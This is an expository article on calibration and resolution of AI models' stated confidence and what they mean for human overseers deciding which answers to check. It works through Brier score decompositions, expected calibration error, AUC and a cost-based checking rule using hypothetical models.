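# Calibration and resolution: what human overseers need from a model's stated confidence

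## What calibration and resolution mean, and what an overseer does with confidence

Calibration and resolution are two properties of stated probabilities. A weather forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it rains, so that 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain turn out wet. They have resolution if rain is much more common after some forecasts than after others. Meteorologists drew the distinction to judge weather forecasts, but it also applies to an AI model that states how likely each of its answers is to be right.

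Many classifiers, such as programs that label images, output a probability for every possible label, which serves as the model's confidence in that label. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text instead, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes estimating their confidence as an open area of research. Some methods use the probabilities the model gives to the words in its answer. Others ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

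An overseer is a person who decides whether to accept, check or override a model's answers. Overseers rarely know in advance which answers are wrong. A model's benchmark score is of limited use to them because it describes the whole set of answers, whereas stated confidence comes with each answer. Whether confidence that is right on average helps an overseer depends on which of the two properties, calibration or resolution, it has and on what the overseer wants to do with it.

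### The two properties

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, defines calibration over the long run. If a person is calibrated, 80% of all the statements they give a probability of .8 are true. The person is overconfident if only 70% are true, and underconfident if 95% are. Because the definition applies to sets of judgements, one false statement given a probability of .7 doesn't prove that a judge is poorly calibrated. But if a judge gives .7 to 10,000 statements and only 25 are true, the judge is poorly calibrated.

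Some psychologists use "calibration" more loosely, for agreement between averages. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* counts participants as calibrated if they believe they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right and did. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, calls this calibration-in-the-large, and calls the match at each separate probability calibration-in-the-small. A model that gives 90% to half its answers and 70% to the other half, and is right on 80% of each half, is calibrated in the large but not in the small. Someone looking at the stated confidence for a single answer needs calibration-in-the-small.

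Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Resolution measures this by how far the share of right answers at each confidence level is from the base rate, the overall share of right answers. Resolution is also one term in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes.

Yates illustrates the difference between calibration and resolution with two stock analysts. The first is perfectly calibrated: when he gives a 20% chance that a price will rise, it rises 20% of the time, and when he gives 70%, it rises 70% of the time. The second is badly miscalibrated but has perfect resolution, because prices always rise after he forecasts 20% and never after he forecasts 70%. Yates would hire the second, since an investor who bought at 20% and sold at 70% could make a fortune. But the investor would have to know that the forecasts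 run backwards, which only a record of past forecasts can show. The example also shows an oddity of resolution, which depends on how outcomes differ between the two forecasts but not on which forecast is higher.

The analysts make event forecasts, which estimate the probability that something will happen in the world. Confidence is the probability that one's own answer is correct, and Yates thought the difference mattered. Suppose a question asks whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. Someone with perfect resolution on questions like this would know exactly which of their answers were wrong, and because there are only two options, they would also know the right answers. When a question has many possible answers, a person or a model can have good reason to distrust an answer without knowing a better one.

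### Three models that are right equally often

Three imaginary models each answer the same 1,000 open-ended questions and get 800 right. Model A's confidence is 80% on every answer. Model B's is 95% on 700 answers and 45% on the other 300. Model C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B, but assigns 99% confidence to the first and 70% to the second.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
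|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| B | 95% | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |
| B | 45% | 300 | 135 | 165 | 45% |
| C | 99% | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |
| C | 70% | 300 | 135 | 165 | 45% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, in the strict sense as well as the loose one. Yet A's confidence is the same on its 200 wrong answers as on its 800 right ones, so an overseer learns nothing from it about where the errors are. With B, 165 of the 200 errors lie among the 300 answers at 45%. Model C is overconfident in both groups, and its average confidence is about 90% against an accuracy of 80%. It still points to the errors exactly as well as B does. (Neither does so perfectly: 35 wrong answers carry the higher figure and 135 right ones the lower.)

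Forecasters like Model A have long been discussed in the forecasting literature. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, considered ten occasions, three of them rainy, and a forecaster with no skill in telling one occasion from another. That forecaster does best by stating 30% every time. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a forecaster a base rate judge. Yates objected to the meteorologists' label "no skill" because choosing the right constant takes knowledge. Most people can't say roughly what share of personal loans end in default, for example, but a banker can. Model A's 80% is likewise useful to someone deciding whether to use the model at all, but it doesn't help that person decide which of 1,000 answers to trust.

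C's fault is also easier for someone else to repair than A's. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, describes a simple form of recalibration that replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed when the forecaster used it. This changes C's 99% to 95% and its 70% to 45%, and the result is model B. It leaves A's 80% unchanged. Li and Steyvers write more generally that recalibration after the fact can often improve calibration, while better discrimination typically requires changes to a model's architecture or training.

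The repair needs a record of past answers, and the new questions must resemble the old ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that anyone correcting a human expert's probabilities must be confident that the real cases are as difficult as those used to work out the correction. An overseer new to model C has no record of its past answers, and will probably take a stated 70% to mean a 70% chance of being right.

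### Three uses of confidence

An overseer's simplest decision is whether to accept or override one answer. Accepting is worthwhile when the probability that the answer is right exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the threshold is 60%. With model A, the overseer accepts everything, including all 200 errors. With B, the overseer accepts the 700 answers at 95% and rejects the rest. With C, an overseer who takes the stated confidence at face value accepts everything, as with A, even though C's confidence levels contained the information needed to do better.

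This use therefore draws on both properties, though miscalibration does harm only when it moves a number across the threshold. An overseer who requires 80% makes the same decisions with B as with C. The decisions would differ only if the threshold were between 45% and 70%, or between 95% and 99%. Lichtenstein and colleagues give a medical example in which one treatment is the better choice once the chance of a condition reaches 40%. A doctor who puts the chance at 45% when 35% would have been calibrated chooses the wrong treatment. An error of the same size far from the threshold would not have changed the choice.

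An overseer may also not have time to check every answer. Choosing which to check depends mostly on how the model's confidence ranks them. Someone who can check 300 of the 1,000 answers starts with the lowest confidence, and with either B or C reaches the group that contains 165 errors. Model A's confidence doesn't rank the answers, and 300 picked at random would contain about 60 errors. Calibration matters when the overseer decides whether it is safe to stop. After the lower group has been checked, B's 95% correctly implies 35 errors among the remaining 700 answers. C's 99% implies seven, so an overseer who believes it will stop too soon if seven errors are tolerable and 35 are not.

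The third use is to weigh the model against another source, such as the overseer's own judgement, a colleague or a second model. The threshold is now the other source's probability of being right, which varies from case to case. If a colleague who disagrees with the model is 60% likely to be right on one question and 90% likely on another, B's 95% is higher than both figures and its 45% is lower than both. A's 80% is higher than the first and lower than the second, whatever the answer. C's 70% would lead the overseer to choose the model over the colleague at 60%, which would be a mistake because answers in that group are right only 45% of the time. Comparing two sources requires their numbers to be on the same scale, so the colleague's calibration matters as much as the model's.

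Li and Steyvers build a mathematical model of this last situation, in which a person follows the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its confidence, is at least as high as their own. They assume the person knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Under that assumption, the result depends on the AI's accuracy and discrimination but not on its calibration. Real overseers don't know how often the AI is right at each level unless someone has kept a record.

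### Where the terms come from

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction should carry a number for the forecaster's certainty. Lichtenstein and colleagues report his results for 1,951 predictions. Those with a weight of 5 ("almost certain") came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for a weight of 4 and 78.7% for a weight of 3 ("doubtful"). The weights separated safer predictions from riskier ones, which is called discrimination and does not require probabilities or even numbers. Calibration does require a probability scale, so nobody could say whether Cooke's weights were calibrated.

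Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, and he introduced the Brier score in a 1950 paper. He also warned, in a passage later writers often overlooked, that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each probability, as well as how closely forecast and observed probabilities match. He noted that forecasts near the extremes are generally the most useful. Sanders (1963) divided forecasting into sorting occasions into classes by how likely the event is and labelling each class with a probability. In those terms, A does no sorting, while C sorts as well as B but labels badly. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into the now-standard terms of reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

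Psychologists studying human judgement adopted Murphy's terms in the 1970s but mostly studied calibration. Yates complained in 1982 that the field had neglected resolution, which he considered the more fundamental skill. He suspected that calibration appealed to people partly because a graph of well-calibrated forecasts looks right. Studies of intelligence analysis later used both measures, as in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). Machine learning has its own recalibration methods, such as Platt scaling (1999), which fits a curve to a classifier's past results.

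The vocabulary has not settled.

| Field | Agreement of stated probability with frequency | Separation of right from wrong, or of events from non-events |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorology | reliability, validity | resolution, sharpness |
| Psychology of judgement | calibration, realism, external validity | resolution |
| Psychology of metacognition | calibration, metacognitive bias | metacognitive sensitivity, discrimination, reliability |
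| Intelligence analysis | calibration, reliability | discrimination, resolution |
| Machine learning | calibration | discrimination, AUC |

"Reliability" is the most confusing of these words because it is used for both calibration and discrimination. Murphy uses it for the calibration term. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a guide to measuring how well people judge their own performance, lists it as a synonym for sensitivity, which is discrimination. Even within meteorology the word can confuse, because the reliability term measures the failure of calibration and a lower figure is therefore better. Merkle and Hartman suggest that "miscalibration" would be a more helpful name. Sanders used "resolution" for a quantity that forecasters should make small, whereas Murphy's resolution should be large.

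AUC, short for area under the curve, also needs care because it is used in two ways. As a measure of confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Li and Steyvers point out that machine-learning papers usually use it to measure how well a classifier's output separates two kinds of case, such as scans with a tumour and scans without. Suppose a program gives every scan either a 95% or a 5% chance of a tumour, and is calibrated at both values. It separates the two kinds of scan very well. But its confidence in its own verdict is always 95%, so that confidence can't help a radiologist find its mistakes, and the overseer of model A has the same problem.

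## The Brier score and its parts

Applied to a model's confidence, the Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 80% confidence, a right answer has a squared error of 0.04 and a wrong one has 0.64. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25 however often it is right.

Good calibration and good sorting both lower the score. Murphy's identity separates their effects:

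Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

### Deriving Murphy's identity

Suppose a model answers N questions using only K different confidence values. Answers with the same confidence value form a group, and k is the group's index, from 1 to K. Model C, which is overconfident but sorts its answers as well as Model B, has two groups.

| Symbol | Meaning | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of answers | 1,000 |
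| pₖ | confidence stated in group k | 0.99 and 0.70 |
| nₖ | number of answers in group k | 700 and 300 |
| oₖ | share of right answers in group k | 0.95 and 0.45 |
| ō | share of right answers overall (the base rate) | 0.80 |

Begin with a single group. A fraction oₖ of its answers are right, and each of these has a squared error of (1 − pₖ)². The other answers, a fraction 1 − oₖ, are wrong and have a squared error of pₖ². The mean squared error in the group is therefore

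oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2oₖpₖ + oₖ

Adding and subtracting oₖ² turns the right-hand side into

(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The square measures how far the stated confidence is from the observed frequency. It is zero when the two are equal, so a model minimises its score by stating the frequency it expects, which is the honesty Brier wanted to encourage. The other part does not contain pₖ. It is zero if the answers in the group are all right or all wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half are right. In C's lower group the square is (0.70 − 0.45)² = 0.0625 and the other part is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the mean squared error is 0.31.

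The Brier score is the average over all groups, with each group weighted by its share of the answers, nₖ/N. Writing Σ for a sum over the K groups:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The sum of squares on the left is reliability. Sanders stopped the decomposition here, and the sum on the right is his version of resolution.

Murphy's identity takes one more step. The weighted average of the group frequencies oₖ is the base rate ō, so Sanders's term equals ō − Σ (nₖ/N)oₖ². The spread of the group frequencies around the base rate is Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)², which expands to Σ (nₖ/N)oₖ² − ō². Substituting one into the other gives

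Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

The term ō(1 − ō) is uncertainty, and the spread subtracted from it is Murphy's resolution. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, derives the same result from the law of total variance, which states that the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups. Sorting moves variance from within the groups to between them, which lowers the score.

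Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived a similar three-part split for every strictly proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best only when the forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Yates preferred the Brier score because the logarithmic score becomes infinite if a single outcome occurs that the forecaster had called impossible, regardless of the other forecasts.

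### The three models scored

All three models are right on 80% of their answers, so uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each. Model A has one group, whose frequency is the base rate, so its resolution is zero. For B and C, resolution is 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.3 × (0.45 − 0.80)² = 0.0525. Only C has a nonzero reliability term, 0.7 × (0.99 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.45)² = 0.0199.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
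|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.16 | 0.1075 |
| C | 0.0199 | 0.0525 | 0.16 | 0.1274 |

C is miscalibrated but still has a better Brier score than A, which is perfectly calibrated, because C's penalty for miscalibration is less than half of its gain from resolution.

The terms can also be understood by comparing the three models' scores. Siegert derived Murphy's identity by comparing a forecast as issued (here, C) with a recalibrated version of it (B) and with a forecast that always states the base rate (A). Uncertainty is A's score, resolution is the improvement in score from A to B, and reliability is the improvement from C to B.

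The Brier score doesn't always favour the model that sorts its answers. If C stated 87% for its lower group instead of 70%, its reliability term would rise to 0.054 and its score to about 0.162, slightly worse than A's. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) calls forecasts "useless" when their reliability term exceeds their resolution, in the sense that the base rate would score better. That is fair if the stated probabilities are taken at face value, but the lower group would still hold most of the errors, so the ranking would be just as useful to an overseer choosing which answers to check.

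In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends on the weather, which the forecaster can't control. When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the term depends on the model's accuracy and is highest when the model is right half the time. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect Brier score of 0. The score measures the stated confidence, so someone choosing a model also has to look at accuracy.

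The uncertainty term also distorts comparisons between forecasters who face different cases. Yates imagined two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, so stating 10% for everyone would have scored 0.09. Among the second doctor's patients, 45% had it, so stating 45% for everyone would have scored 0.2475. Subtracting uncertainty from each score shows that the second doctor is more skilled, despite the worse Brier score.

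Siegert argues that the base rate is often a poor benchmark too. He scored forecasts of average European summer temperature with a relative of the Brier score that applies to quantities rather than events. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple prediction from the previous summer. Similarly, an overseer who already knows that a model is better at history than at arithmetic can sort its answers by subject without any confidence figures. The figures help that overseer only to the extent that they sort the answers within each subject.

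### Recalibrating and merging

The formula for resolution contains the group sizes, the group frequencies and the base rate, but not the stated confidence, pₖ. Yates pointed out that one could compute resolution even if the categories had no numbers, as with a model that marked its answers "red" or "blue". A recalibration that gives every old value its own new value changes the labels but leaves each answer in the same group, so resolution does not change. If the new labels are the observed frequencies, reliability falls to zero, which is how C becomes B.

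A new scale with fewer values than the old one lowers resolution, unless the groups it merges have the same frequency of right answers. Suppose a fourth model has the same upper group as B, but divides the lower 300 answers into 150 at 60%, of which 90 are right, and 150 at 30%, of which 45 are right. Its resolution is 0.0593. Merging the two small groups into one group of 300 at 45% gives model B, whose resolution is 0.0525. The confidence is calibrated both before and after the merger, but an overseer with time for 150 checks could have found 105 errors in the 30% group and can now expect to find only about 82 in 150 answers from the merged group. Merging everything into one group at 80% gives model A.

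Bröcker proved the general rule that if one forecast can be worked out from another alone, it cannot have higher resolution than the original. A one-to-one relabelling can be undone, so each version can be worked out from the other and their resolutions must be equal. A display that rounds percentages to "high", "medium" or "low" cannot be undone, so it can reduce resolution, though it can never increase it.

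### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − pₖ|

Here k numbers the bins, pₖ is the average confidence in bin k, and the vertical bars denote the absolute value of the gap. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes ECE as the mean-absolute counterpart of the calibration term in the Brier score. Like that term, ECE doesn't measure how much the frequencies differ from one bin to another.

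Models A and B both have an ECE of zero, and C's is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.103. ECE therefore doesn't distinguish A, whose confidence is constant, from B, whose confidence sorts the answers, and it ranks C last although C sorts them as well as B. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about models like A, which give their average accuracy for every answer, and reports AUC and the Brier score beside ECE for this reason. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE. This can happen even if that confidence doesn't match the accuracy. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always states 99% has an ECE of only 0.02.

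The problem also appears in real measurements. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 test items, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The first was stated confidence, for which the model chose one of five phrases ranging from certainty to no idea, and the researchers converted the phrase to a probability. The second was the level of agreement among ten sampled answers to each question. The third was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state before it answers.

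| Source of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE, half that of agreement among samples, but it also has half the resolution and the worst Brier score. The models were right on 28% of the items, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence never rose above 50% after calibration. Ghosh and colleagues compare stated confidence to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

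These were small models of an older generation, so the figures are better evidence about ECE than about what current models can do. The ten combinations also differ in difficulty, so some of the resolution in every row probably comes from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, which an overseer who knows the task could do without help.

Recalibration can lower ECE without making confidence more useful for finding errors. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that methods based on it reached a competitive ECE while their AUC remained unsatisfactory. The constants were mostly between 5 and 10, large enough to lower confidence on all questions until its general level was close to the model's accuracy.

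### Resolution about events and about answers

High resolution about events, like the tumour-scan program's high AUC, doesn't mean that overseers can use confidence to find errors. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers 1,000 yes/no questions about the future, giving 500 of the events a 90% chance and 500 a 10% chance. Then 450 of the likely events happen and 50 of the unlikely ones do. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25. Resolution is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16, almost two-thirds of the maximum.

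The same forecasts can also be read as answers. A 90% forecast is a "yes" with 90% confidence, and a 10% forecast is a "no" with 90% confidence. Of these 1,000 answers, 900 are right, so uncertainty is now 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Resolution is zero because every answer has the same confidence. The Brier score is 0.09 either way, because restating a 10% "yes" as a 90% "no" changes only the sign of its error.

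A second forecaster assigns probabilities of 99% or 1% to half the questions and 81% or 19% to the other half, equally often in each direction, and is calibrated throughout. This forecaster also gets 900 answers right, and event resolution is 0.168, only slightly higher than before. But only five of the errors are among the 500 answers at 99% confidence, so someone who checked the 500 answers at 81% would find 95 of the 100 errors. Resolution about answers has risen from 0 to 0.0081, which looks small partly because the maximum is only 0.09.

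Yates's own study of basketball forecasts shows how easily a measurement of confidence in an answer turns into a measurement of event forecasts. His 38 participants picked the winner of each of 20 college games and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. For the analysis, he converted each response into a probability that the home team would win. The decomposition then measured how well participants could tell home wins from home defeats, rather than how well they knew which of their picks were wrong.

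The choice of event can also be arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman describe forecasting tournaments where "alternative A" might be a rise in a share index on one question and an outbreak of fighting on the next. Relabelling the alternatives changes the base rate, and with it the calibration and discrimination terms. They propose averaging the terms over the possible ways of grouping the alternatives. Confidence doesn't have this labelling problem, because the event is always that the answer is right. Published resolution figures for weather forecasts, and for the intelligence forecasts discussed later, are about events, so they are not evidence that a forecaster's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

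### Estimating the terms from data

Murphy's identity is exact when a model uses a limited set of confidence values, each of them often. If nearly every answer has its own value, such as 0.8713, each group contains one answer, and the fraction correct in that group must be 0 or 1. The resolution formula then gives its maximum value even if the confidence is random. Researchers avoid this by putting neighbouring values into bins, but the result then depends on how the bins are chosen.

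Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe measured this dependence in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, using 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than average at points along the equator. Resolution was zero by definition with a single bin. Both resolution and the reliability term rose as the number of bins increased to two, five and ten. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the actual Brier score.

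The discrepancy arises because binning treats different forecasts as if they were the same. An exact sum needs two more terms, one for the variance of the forecasts inside each bin and one for the covariance between forecasts and outcomes there:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

Model B gives a simple check. If a single bin holds all 1,000 answers, reliability and resolution are both zero, and the usual three terms come to 0.16. The within-bin variance is 0.0525, and the within-bin covariance, which by definition includes a factor of two, is 0.105. Adding the variance to 0.16 and subtracting the covariance gives the true score of 0.1075.

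Stephenson and colleagues count the two extra terms as part of resolution because a one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove variation within the bins. This makes resolution much less sensitive to the number of bins. For B, even one bin gives the full 0.0525. Siegert uses score differences, which put the discrepancy into reliability instead. For B in one bin, that would give a negative reliability term, because "recalibrating" every answer to 80% makes the score worse. When this happens, he keeps the original forecasts, which also gives 0.0525.

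Bins are hard to choose for language models because the models state high numbers so often. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. A bin from 90% to 100% would hold 87% of the answers and hide any difference between a 91 and a 99. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) also reports a version of ECE whose bins contain equal numbers of answers, as a check on the usual version. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten bins and found that the three terms combined differed from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for confidence that reasoning models stated in words, and by at most 0.001 for a probe. A difference of that size between two models' reliability terms may come from the binning alone.

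Small samples are a separate problem because they make reliability look worse than it is. If a calibrated model gives 80% to 20 answers, it will often get 15 or 17 right instead of 16. The squared gap is positive in both cases, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Chance can create resolution in the same way. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its answers and attaches ten different confidence values to them at random. The expected resolution in a sample of N answers is about 0.16 × 9/N, which is a negligible 0.0014 with 1,000 answers but 0.014 with 100, more than a quarter of model B's.

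Ferro and Fricker (2012) worked out the direction of these errors in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*. The standard formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while their estimate of resolution can be too high or too low. It is too low when the groups are almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, because their observed frequencies then vary little by chance. Ferro and Fricker showed that no unbiased decomposition exists and proposed a corrected one with smaller biases.

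Siegert's 2013 paper tests the correction on artificial forecasts with a known reliability of 0.0338 and a known resolution of 0.0292. Each of the 100 runs had 250 forecasts with six possible values. The standard formulas overestimated both terms by about 0.003 on average. The correction reduced the average error to about 0.001 for reliability and 0.0003 for resolution, though corrected terms can be negative. The estimates varied between runs by more than the bias, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 for resolution. For a single data set of this size, a margin of error is more useful than the correction.

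The standard terms also give too favourable an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows. Siegert's example of 27 yearly forecasts of whether a summer would be warmer than the one before shows why. All eight forecasts in the top bin came true, so recalibrating by bin means stating 100% for such forecasts from then on, although eight successes are weak evidence for certainty. Recalibrating this way improved the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.116. Fitting a smooth curve instead improved it only to 0.128, and gave an estimated reliability term of 0.010 instead of 0.022. Both improvements were measured on the same 27 years, not on new data.

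### Yates's decomposition and AUC

Yates's alternative needs no bins. It treats the Brier score as the mean squared difference between two quantities, confidence and outcome, and expands it in the usual statistical way:

Brier score = uncertainty + variance of confidence + (mean confidence − base rate)² − 2 × covariance

The squared difference between average confidence and the share of right answers measures how far the model is from calibration-in-the-large. The covariance equals uncertainty multiplied by the gap between average confidence on right answers and average confidence on wrong ones. That gap is easy to interpret, and it is negative when the model is, on average, more confident in its wrong answers.

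| Model | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Variance of confidence | Squared bias | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 87% | 54% | 0.0525 | 0 | 0.0525 |
| C | 94% | 75% | 0.0177 | 0.0106 | 0.0305 |

B and C have the same resolution but different covariances, because covariance depends on the numbers as well as on how the answers are sorted. C's values are closer together, so the gap is smaller. Resolution better shows what an overseer could learn from C with a record of past answers, while the gap is closer to what someone with only the numbers on the screen sees.

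The decomposition can also explain a middling score. In Yates's basketball study, the best forecaster's average probability of a home win was 28 percentage points higher for games the home team won than for games it lost. For the forecaster just above the middle of the ranking, the gap was less than three points. That forecaster could hardly distinguish home wins from losses, and avoided a bad score by usually staying close to one probability.

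The formula can mislead forecasters into minimizing the variance of their confidence, because that variance adds to the score. A constant forecast has zero variance, but it also reduces the covariance to zero. Vieira rearranges the terms into three that can't be negative: a mismatch between the variability of forecasts and outcomes, a shortfall in their correlation, and the squared bias. In this version, all of A's 0.16 comes from the variance mismatch, because its confidence stays constant while its outcomes vary.

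AUC needs no bins either, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is 0.83 for B and C, which put their answers in the same order (counting ties as half), and 0.5 for A. Unlike resolution, AUC falls when higher confidence goes with wrong answers. Yates's stock analyst, whose forecasts are perfectly backwards, has the highest possible resolution but an AUC of 0. An overseer who sees a high resolution figure should therefore check that groups with higher confidence are right more often.

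AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, as long as the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers each stay the same. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove this and show that it isn't true of the Brier score. This makes AUC better for comparing models of different accuracy, but it can hide how many answers an overseer must check to find the errors. Suppose a fifth model makes 200 errors in 10,000 answers rather than in 1,000, and its confidence separates right from wrong exactly as B's does. Its AUC is still 0.83, but its resolution falls from 0.0525 to 0.0011. The lower group again contains 165 of the 200 errors, but they are now spread among about 1,820 answers instead of 300. An overseer who checks the whole group finds an error in one answer out of eleven, compared with more than half of the answers for B.

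## What confidence is worth to someone deciding which answers to check

Whether finding one error in eleven checks is worthwhile depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. Once an overseer has estimated both in the same units, they can work out how much a model's confidence is worth to them.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 and always repairs an error, and that a missed error costs L. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, accepting it unchecked costs qL on average. Checking it costs 1 whether it is wrong or not. The overseer should therefore check when

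qL > 1, which is the same as q > 1/L

For example, if a check takes an hour and a missed error wastes three hours, L is 3. The overseer should then check every answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong, which means every answer with calibrated confidence below 67%.

The rule comes from weather forecasting. Someone who can protect against bad weather at a cost C, and would otherwise risk a loss L, should do so when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather-forecasting system, traces this model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies it to the choice between releasing an AI's answer and sending it to a human reviewer. If the answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss from a released fault, but not when it costs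 40%.

### The three models with a price on errors

Models A, B and C each get 800 of 1,000 questions right. With L = 3, their confidence leads to these decisions:

- **A** states 80% for everything. A 20% chance of error is below one third, so the overseer checks nothing, and the 200 errors cost 600.
- **B** states 95% for 700 answers and 45% for 300. The overseer checks the 300, which costs 300 and repairs 165 errors. The other 35 errors cost 105, for a total of 405.
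- **C** sorts the answers as B does but states 99% and 70%. An overseer who takes 70% at face value sees a 30% chance of error, just below one third, and so checks nothing and loses 600.

Recalibration changes C's 70% to 45%, which makes C's confidence worth as much as B's. An overseer who knew which 200 answers were wrong would check only those and pay 200. B's confidence saves 195 of the 400 that this knowledge would save.

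The saving also depends on the quality of the checks. If a check finds only a fraction r of errors, the threshold for checking rises from 1/L to 1/(rL). With L = 3 and a reviewer who finds 60% of errors, the threshold is 56%. The answers in B's lower group are wrong 55% of the time, so 300 checks would save the equivalent of only 297 checks, and B is worth no more than A.

With perfect checks again, the total cost for other values of L is as follows.

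| Cost of a missed error (L) | Threshold (1/L) | A | B | C at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 33% | 600 | 405 | 600 |
| 5 | 20% | 1,000 | 475 | 475 |
| 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 650 | 650 |
| 50 | 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,050 |

Model A always leads the overseer to the better of two blanket policies, checking nothing or checking everything. B's advantage over A is largest at L = 5, where the threshold equals the overall error rate of 20%. The two blanket policies are equally good there, so an overseer who can't sort the answers has no reason to prefer either.

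C's overconfidence does no harm at L = 5 or L = 10, because both of its stated figures fall on the correct side of the threshold. At L = 50, it leads the overseer to believe that only 1% of the answers in the upper group are wrong, leave them unchecked, and lose 1,750 on the 35 errors there. Although C sorts the answers much better than A, an overseer who takes C's figures at face value loses twice as much as with A.

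Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple test for such cases. He writes for doctors who treat patients above some level of predicted risk, but the algebra is the same for checking. Call an answer flagged if its stated chance of error is above 1/L. Then:

saving over checking nothing = flagged answers × L × (their error rate − 1/L)

saving over checking everything = unflagged answers × L × (1/L − their error rate)

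For B with L = 3, the first is 300 × 3 × (0.55 − 0.333) = 195 and the second is 700 × 3 × (0.333 − 0.05) = 595. Confidence is useful if both are positive. The formulas use observed error rates, and stated confidence affects the results only by determining which answers the overseer flags.

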